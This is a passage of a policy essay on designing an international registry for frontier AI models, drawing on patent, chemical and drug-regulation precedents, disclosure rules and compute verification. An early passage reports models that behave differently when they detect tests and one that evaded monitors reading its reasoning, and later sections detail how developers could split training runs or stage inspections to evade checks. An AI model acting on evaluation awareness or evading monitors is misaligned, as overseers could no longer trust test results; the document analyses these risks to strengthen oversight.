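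Showing that a model is not dangerous is even harder. If a model fails a dangerous task 300 times in a row, its true success rate could be as high as 1%, because a model with that rate would fail all 300 attempts about one time in twenty (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). That result would be reassuring if few people attempted the task, but much less so if the model answered millions of requests a day.

An assessment can also go out of date. Larkfield might retrain the model, loosen a filter or connect it to new tools within weeks of the test. Even if Larkfield changes nothing, outsiders may find ways to get more capability from the same weights.

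Some models behave differently when they detect a test, according to the International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and covered in Vietnam Investment Review's *International report maps AI safety landscape*. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026, records more signs that the model detected it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. These findings undermine the calculation about 300 failures, which assumes that the model would behave the same way with real users as it does in tests.

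Such an error does more harm when governments share one assessment. When a searching authority misses a document, the Swedish, American and Indian offices each have a chance to find it. If all the members of an AI registry relied on one institute, and a model had behaved well only because it detected that institute's tests, every government would be wrong at once. Several institutes using different methods would have a better chance of catching the error. The patent offices' joint searches suggest that even the second and third assessments would add something.

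### Chemicals and cancer drugs

Governments already accept foreign safety tests in other fields. In 1981, the members of the OECD agreed on the Mutual Acceptance of Data for chemicals. If a laboratory in one member country tests a chemical according to the OECD's test guidelines and principles of good laboratory practice, the other members must accept the data when they assess that chemical. They don't have to accept each other's conclusions, so one government can ban a pesticide that another allows, even when both have the same data.

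In the 1970s, American officials discovered that Industrial Bio-Test, a large commercial laboratory, had falsified many of the studies it sold to manufacturers. The OECD's principles therefore cover matters such as record-keeping, the storage of samples and who is responsible for each study. National inspectors visit the laboratories and audit individual studies, and teams from other countries evaluate the inspectors. Countries outside the OECD can join on the same terms, and several have, including India and Brazil. In 2019 the OECD estimated the savings at more than €300 million a year, mostly from tests that companies didn't have to repeat.

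This arrangement fits AI better than the PCT does in one respect, because it deals with laboratory evidence instead of a search of public documents. Governments can also accept data more easily than they can defer to an opinion. But the arrangement depends on test guidelines detailed enough that two laboratories have little room to differ, and the AI institutes are still discussing questions as basic as how to debug a test. Chemical test results are also easier to rely on elsewhere, because a pure chemical is the same in every laboratory and cannot recognise a test.

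Regulators of cancer drugs share their reasoning as well as their data. In 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) started Project Orbis, in which a company applies to the FDA and one or more partner agencies at about the same time. Partners have included the regulators of Australia, Brazil, Canada, Israel, Singapore, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The reviewers exchange documents and discuss difficult points, but each agency makes its own decision. If a partner receives the application much later, the FDA can pass on its completed review.

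In its first year, Orbis received 60 applications covering 16 projects and produced 38 approvals. The median time to approval was 4.2 months at the FDA and 4.4 months at its partners, so patients outside the United States didn't have to wait much longer. But these were promising treatments that the companies were keen to sell, and the companies supplied standardised clinical data. Orbis is also a small group of experienced regulators who can question each other's work. That makes it a good model for cooperation between A and B if both have testing institutes, but it offers less to C.

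### What would persuade a government to rely on foreign tests

A government that can't test models itself will use a foreign assessment because it would otherwise have to rely on the developer's claims. Some patent offices similarly accept search reports because they can't search further themselves. Governments with their own testing institutes will want to check an assessment before using it.

They could start with the test records. Suppose B's institute runs 2,000 tests on Larkfield's model and stores each prompt, answer and score. A's staff could pick 100 at random and grade them again. If B had scored 3% of the tests wrongly, A would find at least one error about 95% of the time (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰), while regrading only a twentieth of the tests. The check would catch careless or biased grading but wouldn't show whether B had chosen the right tests, so A should also be able to request a few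 of its own.

The report would need to describe each test in as much detail as the developer's own dossier does. It would also need to name the testers' tools and the kinds of change that would make the results out of date. B's government should use the same report for its own decision. If it repeated all the tests first, A and C would draw the conclusion WIPO warned about in the case of patent offices that repeat their own searches.

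A second institute should take part in every full assessment, using its own methods. Applicants' reluctance to pay for joint patent searches suggests that developers wouldn't volunteer for this. But there are few frontier models, and missing a danger could do far more harm than granting a bad patent, so it would be reasonable to make the second assessment compulsory.

Even a well-documented assessment might not persuade a government that doubted the assessor's motives. A patent office can search its own citizens' applications without raising much suspicion, because others can read the documents it cites. B's institute would raise more suspicion if it cleared a model from B's largest technology company or found fault with that company's main competitor. The members' assembly could reduce the problem by choosing at least one of the two institutes from a state with no leading developer. But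 it might struggle to find such an institute with enough skilled testers, and the developer's home government would still have to let that institute use the model.

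## What stays secret and what is published

A government that can stop a foreign institute from testing a model could also stop B and C from reading parts of the dossier. The PCT fixes who may read an application and when, but lets each member state make exceptions for national security.

### The PCT's timetable for disclosure

Article 30 of the treaty keeps a new application secret from almost everyone except the applicant and the offices that process it. Member states' patent offices may ask for a copy a year after the priority date, so governments can read an application about six months before the public can. Before publication, a national office may tell outsiders only the receiving office, the applicant's name, the filing date, the application number and the title.

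Article 21 requires the International Bureau to publish the application promptly after month 18, even if no state has granted a patent. The searching authority's written opinion goes online too, according to WIPO's guide for applicants. The Bureau may cut passages that offend public order or disparage others, but it must state where it made each cut and how many words it removed.

The Swedish firm accepts publication because competitors who read about its valve can't lawfully sell it in any country where the firm obtains a patent. The firm can withdraw the application until the Bureau finishes preparing to publish it.

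A patent does not stop a foreign government from learning from the application. Keller (2026) argues in *Every Patent Is a Spy Report* that the audience for patents has changed and that filings now form the world's largest open-source intelligence database.

### Foreign-filing licences and secrecy orders

Under Article 27(8), nothing in the treaty limits a state's freedom to take measures it considers necessary for its national security. The treaty doesn't define national security.

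The United States uses two such measures. The first is the foreign-filing licence, a permission to apply for a patent abroad. An application to the American patent office counts as a request for this licence, but an inventor who wants to file abroad before filing in the United States must petition for one. USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) estimates that 6,948 such petitions arrive each year, along with 144 from applicants who mistakenly filed abroad without a licence.

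The second measure is the secrecy order. Patent office staff compare applications with a list of sensitive technologies and send possible matches to the relevant government agency. If the head of that agency concludes that publication would harm national security, the patent office must impose an order. The inventor then may not disclose the invention, and the office will neither publish the application nor grant a patent. The mildest order still permits filing in certain countries.

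If the inventor has filed through the PCT, the American office does not forward the application to the International Bureau while the order is in force. If the order stays in force too long, the international application ends because the Bureau has not received its copy. Other member states may never learn that the application existed.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* counts 6,471 secrecy orders in effect at the end of fiscal year 2024. The government imposed 356 new orders that year, up from 125 the year before. A web article, *National Security and the Suppression of Invention*, gives a total of 6,543 for 2025, with 102 new orders and 30 removed, which is exactly consistent with the 2024 count. Each order expires after a year unless an agency asks for a renewal, but agencies rarely let one lapse. In 2024 the government lifted 40, less than 1% of those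 in effect when the year began.

Most secrecy orders cover inventions by the government or its contractors. Nestor (2026), in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*, finds that private inventors receive about 15 new orders a year and have little warning, because the current list of sensitive technologies is classified. A 1971 list that has since been released included solar generators and inflatable boats. Inventors can ask for compensation, but a 1980 congressional report called that right "more illusory than real". Nestor also argues that the orders have become less effective since 2013, when a change in the law gave inventors more freedom to disclose an invention before filing, because an order can't make a public invention secret again.

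### Why full publication would be a bad bargain for a developer

If Larkfield published its whole dossier, it would give up its secrets as the Swedish firm does, but competitors could use them immediately. Attackers could also learn from a record of failed filter tests which requests get through, and a thief could use a plan for protecting the model's weights to look for gaps.

Patent law can treat dangerous contents as a rare exception. American applicants file tens of thousands of international applications a year, but the US government imposes at most a few hundred secrecy orders a year on all American inventions. In an AI registry, by contrast, nearly every dossier on a frontier model would contain something the developer's home government had good reason to keep secret.

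The 18-month delay would also suit AI poorly. Larkfield would probably have replaced the model by then, so its training methods would be worth less to competitors. But customers need to know about the model's dangers on the day of release, and 18 months might be too soon to publish a trick for getting past its filters, because the trick might still work on the company's newer models. The registry would therefore need to set separately who can read each part of the dossier and when.

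### Four levels of access

| Who may read it | Contents | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Developer and model; registration date; dangers tested and by whom; main conclusions of the developer and the assessor; serious incidents, once it is safe to describe them | Customers and researchers need it, and it gives attackers little help |
| Regulators in all member states | Computation figures; safety case; test conditions and success rates; full assessment report; known weaknesses of the safeguards in general terms | A government can't judge a conclusion without the evidence behind it |
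| The filing state only | Detailed architecture; security plans for the weights; plans for future models | Only this state can inspect the sites and enforce its orders there, and extra copies help thieves |
| Inspectors on the developer's premises | Weights; the model without its filters; prompts that defeat the filters; transcripts with dangerous instructions | Inspectors need to use or see these but not keep them, and nobody can recall a stolen copy |

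It is harder to decide when to disclose planned training runs. By analogy with the five facts in Article 30, the registry could announce each run as soon as a developer registered it, but this would tell competitors when to expect Larkfield's next model. The registry could instead tell governments immediately and tell the public when Larkfield released the model. If Larkfield only used the model internally, the registry could publish the entry 18 months after registration, so that the public would still learn about it.

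Sample outputs cause a different problem because they could contain dangerous instructions, yet the AI Office already receives some under the EU's code. If those samples stayed on Larkfield's premises, the AI Office could no longer collect them. The EU would probably insist on keeping the right to do so in its regional module.

### How the EU shares chemical dossiers

Someone also has to decide which level each page belongs to. Developers deciding alone would have an incentive to mark too much as secret. REACH, the EU's main chemical safety law, provides a tested alternative. A company registers a substance with the European Chemicals Agency, and authorities in every EU country can use the dossier.

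Under Article 119 of REACH, the agency must publish the substance's hazard classification and the results of toxicity studies. It also publishes other details, such as the approximate tonnage and summaries of the studies, unless the company gives reasons for secrecy that the agency accepts. Article 118 normally protects the full composition of a mixture, the exact tonnage and the company's links with its customers, but the agency may release these in an emergency. Governments outside the EU can receive confidential information if an agreement obliges them to protect it.

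An AI registry could copy the rule that a company must justify secrecy and an outside body decides, but the lists of what to publish and what to protect would be harder to copy. REACH publishes safety findings and protects commercial details, which works because a toxicity result helps workers protect themselves and gives little new help to a poisoner. The detailed results of an AI test can be dangerous, so the registry would often have to publish only the conclusion. A company that disagrees with the chemicals agency can also go to the EU's courts, whereas Larkfield and the governments of A, B and C would have no shared court unless they created one.

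### The cryptography findings of 2026

While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, a danger that affected every country. In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, the two American companies wrote that they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They saw no immediate threat to the public, and the newer "post-quantum" standards, which should also withstand quantum computers, don't share the weaknesses.

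The public had first heard of the findings three days earlier, when the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting cryptography in current use (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The NSA also urged the operators of the most sensitive government networks to move to the newer standards faster. But officials and the companies had been discussing the matter privately since the summer, according to VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*. The administration asked the companies to pause this work, and officials feared, among other things, that China could steal it.

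If the registry had existed, the findings would have counted as a new dangerous ability and required an update to the dossier. The United States would almost certainly have used its national security exception. Withholding the methods was reasonable, because anyone who had them might be able to attack systems that take years to replace. Other governments could start replacing their own systems without the methods, but they needed a warning, and any that first heard in December lost months of preparation. Washington briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). A country like state C would have had less reason to expect a briefing.

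The NSA also has mixed motives, because it breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones. European experts already fear depending on American intelligence in this area, according to UNN's *Європу непокоїть можливий контроль США над шифруванням через ШІ*, a Ukrainian summary of a Politico article. Secrecy also may not give defenders much time, because, as Anthropic and OpenAI pointed out, laboratories outside the United States are doing research too.

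The registry could let state A withhold the method but require it to tell every member, within perhaps two weeks, what was at risk and how to respond. Even that warning would carry some danger, since naming a weak algorithm shows attackers where to look. Anthropic and OpenAI did not name any algorithms. But vague warnings also do harm. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that rattled markets. A reasonable compromise would be to notify governments confidentially first, then the public once the most important systems were safe.

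### Keeping the rules secret

The United States has also withheld its rules for reviewing models. The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the federal testing framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August 2026 and sued in September. The administration then declined to produce key documents despite an agreement it had made with the group that month, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

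In a letter of 30 October, the government withheld all 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) lists them as the seven-page framework, a draft executive order, and 28 messages to AI companies about the "trusted partners" cleared for early access to a model. The government cited national security, a law on sharing cybersecurity information, confidential commercial information, and the privacy of presidential and legal advice.

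The administration has a plausible case for keeping the messages secret, because they draw on companies' confidential customer lists. Withholding the entire framework is harder to justify. Officials have to hide the questions in a cyber benchmark, because a developer could train a model on them, and they might want to hide the passing score. But they could publish the deadlines, the appeal procedure and the legal basis without revealing either. Allen (2026) objects in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the executive branch is choosing which companies may release their products and which customers get access, with no outside oversight. VandeHei's report strengthens that objection because it describes NSA reviews that the public barely knew about and several models that the administration rejected or pulled back.

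In June the Trump administration reportedly told the Commerce Department's testing body to stop issuing public reports on leading models' capabilities (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). If state A did the same, states B and C wouldn't know what A had found or what it had looked for. The registry should therefore require each member state to publish its review procedure, even if it keeps the test questions secret.

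### What state B could do with a missing section

The government released none of the records, but its letter came with an index that gave each one's date, length and legal ground for secrecy. Protect Democracy learned from the index that the framework was seven pages long and dated 31 July. The registry could require a similar index from any state that withheld part of a dossier, much as the PCT requires the International Bureau to mark its omissions.

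With an index, B could learn something from seeing that a section is missing. Suppose one model in ten has dangerous cyberattack abilities, and A withholds the cyber results for 90% of those models and 10% of the others. Out of 100 models, A would withhold the results for nine dangerous ones and nine harmless ones. B could therefore infer that a model with missing cyber results had a 50% chance of being dangerous, up from 10%. A could prevent this inference by always withholding the cyber results, but the other members would soon notice that it never shared any.

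B could also refuse to let Larkfield sell the model until B's own testers had seen the missing results. Because B is a large market, Larkfield would have a reason to press its home government for permission to share them. C has little bargaining power, but it could wait for B's decision and follow it.

Neither country could do this with a model that Larkfield used only internally. If A withheld the results, B would have the registration date, the index and perhaps a warning. That is more than most governments have now, but B still couldn't judge the danger for itself. The registry would be least useful to B in such a case, even though an unreleased model might be the most capable one in existence.

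### More readers, more copies

If more governments can read a dossier, someone is more likely to notice a mistake or a biased judgement. Small states with access can also decide on the evidence instead of following a powerful neighbour. But a member government might pass Larkfield's secrets to a competitor at home, and the company might put less in its dossier if it expected that. Every additional copy also gives hackers another target.

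In December 2020 the European Medicines Agency, a regulator shared by EU countries, disclosed a cyberattack in which intruders obtained documents that companies had submitted about Covid-19 vaccines. Some of the material later appeared online, and the agency found that someone had altered part of it in a way that could undermine trust in the vaccines. Thieves who stole a safety dossier could likewise use its real contents and spread false ones.

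The number of copies affects the risk considerably. Suppose that each government holding a copy has a 1% chance of a break-in each year and that the break-ins are independent. The chance of at least one break-in among *n* holders is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

If each holder independently had a 1% chance of a leak each year, the annual chance of at least one leak would be about 3% for three holders, 26% for 30, and 80% for 159, the number of states in the PCT. The real figures would depend heavily on the least secure governments, but the risk would still grow with each one added. The benefit of extra readers probably grows more slowly, because a tenth team of experts is less likely than the second to find something new.

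This favours sharing the conclusions and warnings widely and the detailed evidence narrowly. C could receive the regulators' version of Larkfield's dossier only when the company wanted to deploy the model there, and C's officials could read the file on a system that blocks downloads. The registry could also record who opened each page. Sierra IP Law's *Invention Secrecy Act of 1951* explains that American patent law similarly requires anyone who reviews an application for a possible secrecy order to sign and date an acknowledgement.

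The central secretariat would then need to store only the public summaries, the indexes and a hash of each confidential document, which wouldn't reveal its contents. But if the only full copy stayed in state A, its government could cut off everyone else's access during a dispute. An encrypted second copy in another member state would prevent that, but it would also give hackers one more place to attack.

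## How anyone would know that filings are true and complete

Hashes and spare copies can show that nobody has altered Larkfield's dossier since it arrived, but not that the dossier was true when filed or that Larkfield filed one for every model it trained. The PCT has no inspectors to check either point, and the patent system mostly doesn't need inspectors.

### Why patents need no inspectors

An inventor who doesn't file gives up a possible patent and harms nobody else. An invalid patent does harm others, but they can challenge it. A company accused of infringement has a strong reason to look for evidence that the patent is invalid, as Milburn did when Davis-Bournonville sued it over the welding apparatus.

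A developer may gain by hiding a training run. It avoids the paperwork, keeps its plans from competitors and may release its model sooner, while the people a dangerous model could hurt don't know the run took place. Suppose a developer would gain €20 million by not filing and has a one-in-four chance of getting caught. A fine would have to exceed €80 million to outweigh the gain. California's maximum is $1 million, and the EU's limit of 3% of turnover reaches €80 million only for companies with a turnover above about €2.7 billion. A registry therefore needs either very large fines or a good chance of catching developers that don't file.

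Governments have built little that would help anyone detect a false or incomplete filing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) examined the EU's AI Act, a US executive order that has since lapsed and Britain's voluntary testing scheme, and found no independent technical check on the computation that developers report.

A registry would have to check that developers register every qualifying run, that their computation figures are right, and that their safety claims are true. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, reason that a cheat will pick whichever check is easiest to defeat, so the system is only about as reliable as its weakest part.

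### Finding every run

Developers that rent their chips leave records with a cloud provider. For billing, the provider already tracks which chips each customer uses and for how long, and it usually knows how much power the chips draw. Ansari rates these records as usable today. Heim, Fist and colleagues argued in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that providers should be legally required to help regulators. The US order of 2023 briefly required providers to report foreign customers who trained large models, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025, before anyone could learn how well the reporting would work when customers tried to evade it.

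Providers could also prevent unregistered runs. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's 2025 brief, *Verification of Frontier AI*, describes a system in which developers notify their government or an international body before training a highly capable model. The provider then confirms the notification before supplying the chips. The board considers this technically feasible but does not address the politics. With a registry, a provider could ask for the run's registration number, much as a bank asks for a tax number.

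The provider would still have to recognise a large training run that the customer didn't mention. Software that analyses power use, network traffic and chip activity has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, according to Ansari. But that figure comes from customers who weren't hiding anything, and nobody has systematically tested the software on customers who disguise their work.

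Checking filings would also require knowing who a compute provider's customers are. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposed adapting the identity checks that banks use against money laundering. These checks would cover a customer's owners as well as its name. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) reports that some critics consider them incompatible with privacy law.

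The United States has begun to require something similar, for a different purpose. Since January, a rule (Federal Register, 2026) has required companies in China that receive certain American chips under licence to screen anyone who uses them remotely. *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access* (Haslam, 2026) reports that in November the Commerce Department issued a broader rule to stop Chinese firms from renting chips they can't buy. A bill introduced in June would allow but not require cloud providers to report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries (*US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole*, 2026). These measures could give providers the staff and software that a registry would need, but they target foreign adversaries, so they offer little help in finding an unregistered run by a domestic developer.

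A developer that owns its chips has no provider to report its training runs, so a registry would need a record of who owns the chips. Very few factories make advanced chips, so a register could track each new chip from the factory, and Ansari expects this to be possible fairly soon. Existing chips are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, cite research by Epoch AI that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million have Chinese owners and the rest belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving around a million unaccounted for.

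Registered chips can also move. One way to locate them is to time their replies to a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server, though this doesn't show what the chip is doing. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require some way of checking the location of exported chips. Nvidia's representatives privately told one of the bill's sponsors that the company could do this, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), although its industry association had called the requirement "potentially infeasible".

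Finally, somebody has to look for undeclared data centres. Satellites reliably detect sites that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough power for 10,000 H100s (an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a yardstick). Koopmanschap and Barten describe an image classifier that found every site above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. A site with 1,000 H100s has cooling equipment much like a hospital's, and one with 100 fits inside a shipping container.

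Those sizes matter because a developer can make up for having fewer chips by training for longer. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at 35% utilisation, 10,000 of them need about 11 months to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, but only 33 days to reach 10²⁵. A site with 1,000 chips would reach 10²⁵ in 11 months. Satellites could therefore help check compliance with California's threshold reasonably well if nobody tried to hide, but a developer could cross the EU's in a building that looks ordinary from above. If developers did try to hide, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that even sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s would escape detection. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is more optimistic about the lower end of that range. It says that intelligence services could probably locate a site with about 10,000, and that authorities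 could find smaller ones through sales records and interviews with the technicians who build data centres.

### Inspections and dummy servers

Inspectors can visit a data centre, count the chips and compare serial numbers with the register. Governments already do this for export controls, and *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates it as an established and highly effective method. It is also expensive, and people can stage what the inspectors see. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The indictment alleges that non-working copies with the right labels and serial numbers stood in for the missing servers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection.

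Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check that the equipment works and to confirm the identity of everyone they meet. They also suggest a cheaper test, in which the authority picks a few chips at random and gives the owner 24 to 48 hours to deliver them to a nearby embassy. An owner who had shipped the chips abroad would struggle to get them back in time. Surprise is important to both methods, but Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the bill requires only "periodic" audits and lets officials choose a different method instead.

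Inspectors who visit only declared sites can also miss the main violation. The International Atomic Energy Agency concentrated on declared nuclear facilities in Iraq and failed to detect a secret weapons programme in the late 1980s. It later began to judge each country's nuclear activities as a whole, using many sources of information. An AI registry would have to do the same, because a developer with a secret cluster could show inspectors only the one it had declared.

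### Three proposals for pooling the records

Each of these records covers one company or one country. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, Robert Trager, director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, called for an international reporting regime covering both developers and compute providers. According to the initiative's *Importance of AI international reporting regimes highlighted at key summits* (2024), Trager argued that it would help detect developers that split one model's training across several providers and countries to avoid scrutiny. To protect customers, providers would report only metadata where possible, such as how many chips a customer used, and not the customer's code or data. Trager accepted that governments might need some national security exemptions.

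*Enhancing Global AI Governance through Compute Resource Management*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes a Global Compute Registry run by a new international consortium with the G7's support. Owners of large computing clusters would report each cluster's location and capacity, and any transfer of chips, especially to a country outside the scheme. They would also verify each user's identity and report who was using the cluster and for what. An AI registry could compare these reports with developers' own filings. If a cluster owner reported that a company was training a general-purpose model and the company had filed nothing, the secretariat could ask the company why.

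A third idea is a public register of chip owners. Chip makers would give each chip an identifier that is hard to forge, and buyers and sellers would both confirm every sale. Journalists and researchers could then look for gaps that officials had missed or preferred to ignore. One objection is that a list of data centres is also a list of military targets. Baker and colleagues consider the danger manageable, since the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, and information about who owns chips is much less sensitive than how the owners use them. Publication would still expose companies' investment plans to competitors, so a registry might publish totals for each owner and give the exact sites only to governments.

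The three proposals would help most with finding missing filings, and the Global Compute Registry would also provide some evidence about the size of a run. None of the three would show whether a model was safe.

### Checking the computation figure

Once a developer has registered a run, an auditor can compare the computation it reported with the cloud provider's bills. Avellar and Grunewald propose that cloud providers calculate each customer's computation by the hardware method and report the totals twice a year to the government or to accredited auditors. They rate this as a new method of medium effectiveness that could be working within about a year.

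Suppose Larkfield rents 40,000 chips for 100 days. At full speed, they would perform about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the planned run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ implies a utilisation of 35%. If Larkfield reported only 6 × 10²⁵, the implied utilisation would be 17%, and an auditor would want to know why the company had paid for so much idle time. If it reported 1.08 × 10²⁶, which is 10% too low, the implied utilisation of 31% would look normal. An auditor can therefore use bills to detect a large understatement but not a small one, which matters only when a run is close to a threshold.

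Larkfield could answer that half the chips had been doing something else, such as serving customers. The auditor would then need an account of everything the cluster did. Baker and colleagues describe how power meters and other sensors could estimate a cluster's total activity, which the declared uses would have to match. An inspector could also choose a short stretch of the training at random, rerun it on a trusted computer from the developer's saved copies of the model, and check whether the result matches. Ansari judges that such methods still need research. One unsolved problem, listed by Baker and colleagues, is how to detect data and code that a dishonest developer has designed to fool the test.

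The most direct solution is to have the chips record how much computation they perform. H100s already contain counters that track operations, but engineers designed them to find faults, and a determined owner could tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure versions and another four years to get them into enough data centres, a total of five and a half to eight years. Every developer would keep using older chips in the meantime.

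Experts disagree about whether rival governments could ever rely on such hardware. Estimates given to the UN board ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". For the next few years, the registry would therefore have to depend on bills, power records and auditors.

### Checking the safety claims

Larkfield can report every operation correctly and still mislead governments about what its model can do. It might leave out the worst test results, or submit one version of the model for testing and release another.

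An independent auditor could detect such an omission by comparing the dossier with the company's own records of every test it ran. How well this works depends on how much the auditor is allowed to see. Ansari describes a scale with four levels of assurance for AI audits. At the top level, auditors arrive at short notice, take sample chips apart and look for signs of active deception, but the scale's creators considered the highest levels not currently feasible. An ordinary audit relies largely on the developer's cooperation, so it will find carelessness more often than fraud.

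Hashes could show whether the tested version is the released one, if the auditor can see which weights are running. Confidential computing could help, by using a protected area of a chip to run an agreed program on data that neither side reveals to the other, and then signing the result. Baker and colleagues report that Britain's AI Security Institute has tried the technique with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined, but they expect that hackers could defeat current versions. Ansari adds that the protection doesn't yet extend across several AI chips at once, and a frontier model needs many.

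Employees can report all three kinds of cheating without any new technology, since an engineer may know about a secret cluster, a false computation figure or a deleted test result. Baker and colleagues think governments could quickly introduce whistleblower programmes and staff interviews, but how well these work depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. The registry could let employees report confidentially to its secretariat, in case their own government is protecting the company. Since a report might be mistaken or malicious, the secretariat should treat it as grounds for an inspection rather than as proof.

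Neither auditors nor employees can report a danger that nobody at the company has noticed. The UN board warns that current techniques for studying a model's internals are inadequate for verifying to outsiders how it works, and that even the developer has difficulty checking many of its properties. A false safety claim may be an honest mistake, and only further testing by people with their own methods is likely to reveal it.

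### Larkfield splits its run

Suppose states A and B both require developers to register training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. A developer called Larkfield trains a model halfway at a cloud provider in A, using 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The model has 500 billion parameters at two bytes each, so its weights take up one terabyte and fit on a portable drive. Larkfield copies them to B, where a subsidiary with a different name rents chips from another provider and finishes the training with another 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The full run used 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but Larkfield registers nothing, arguing that neither half crossed the threshold.

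*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) uses the term "compute structuring" for dividing a large training run into parts too small to require reporting. This resembles the way criminals divide a large sum into deposits too small for a bank to report.

| Record | What it would show | Would it reveal the split? |
|---|---|---|
| Report from one provider | One customer used 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | No |
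| Both reports, matched by customer name | Two customers that seem unrelated | No |
| Both reports, matched by ultimate owner | One company used 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Partly: the halves could be two separate models |
| Register of chip owners | The providers own the chips | No |
| Satellite images and electricity use | Two busy data centres | No |
| Inspection of either site | The right chips in the right place | No, unless inspectors also examine the work |
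| Hashes of the saved models | The run in B began with the model that A's run produced | Yes |
| Honest parameter and token counts | The whole model needed 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Yes |
| Report from an employee | The company's plan | Yes |

The easiest record to obtain that would raise suspicion is the two providers' reports, matched by owner. Those reports would exist only if providers had to report customers whose usage was well below the threshold for a run. If they reported only customers above 10²⁶ FLOP, neither would report Larkfield.

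Baker and colleagues suggest leaving a margin for such cases, for example by setting the limit for each check at half the overall threshold. A limit of 5 × 10²⁵ would catch Larkfield's two halves, but if the company used three providers, each third would be 4 × 10²⁵, below the limit. Ansari cites a calculation that a developer could have trained BLOOM, an open model from 2022, in 58 pieces of 10²² FLOP each. A lower limit catches more pieces but also covers more ordinary customers, who lose privacy for little benefit. A reasonable compromise would be to have providers send brief totals at a low limit and follow up only when one owner's totals add up to a large run.

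The reports also have to reach the same office. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that cloud providers share information, as banks do to detect fraud. If state A exempted its provider on national security grounds, state B would see only the second half of the run. Larkfield could likewise move part of the run to a country outside the registry. The saved models' hashes would still show that the parts were connected, but only if the law required developers to record the hashes and an auditor could check that none were missing.

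### Better algorithms and smaller runs

Every check based on computation gets weaker as developers learn to get the same results with less of it. Koopmanschap and Barten find that the search for hidden data centres would fail first, because small sites look like other buildings. Companies have also trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents and linked by ordinary internet connections. The computers used to train one such model, INTELLECT-1, had to synchronise only once every 38 minutes. Ansari cites a sceptic, Mueller, who argues that AI computing is "just distributed computing" and that controlling it would require controlling nearly all computers. Developers can also improve a model's capabilities after training by letting it use more computation on each answer. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* says a cloud provider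 might not always notice this.

Baker and colleagues accept that governments probably can't stop a given capability from eventually spreading. They would use verification to watch the most advanced models, so that governments have time to prepare defences before cheaper versions appear. On this view, it doesn't matter much if a small company can secretly reproduce last year's model. The argument is weaker if a small run can produce something new. Anthropic disclosed that it trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, which shows that a run that produces a record-setting model need not be among the largest.

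Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a chip register follows each chip individually, so it still works when training runs get smaller, though it costs more as it covers more owners. If governments tracked every new AI chip from the factory, they would have to search only for those already sold. Kryś and colleagues likewise think that export controls will remain useful even if training becomes more dispersed. But chip registers and export controls both depend on a few factories continuing to make nearly all advanced chips, and China is investing heavily to end its dependence on them.

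*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that governments may need cautious thresholds, because developers can combine several small data centres for one large run. Lower thresholds would bring in many more companies, so the registry would do better to check each large developer's whole computing budget than look for individual large runs. Even a company that trains a frontier model efficiently uses a great deal of computation to run experiments, generate synthetic data and serve customers. An auditor who accounted for all of it would have a good chance of finding an unregistered run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, whether it was above or below the threshold. These audits would not cover hidden clusters or developers with small budgets, for which the registry would have to rely mainly on employees and intelligence services.

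## What happens when each state decides later

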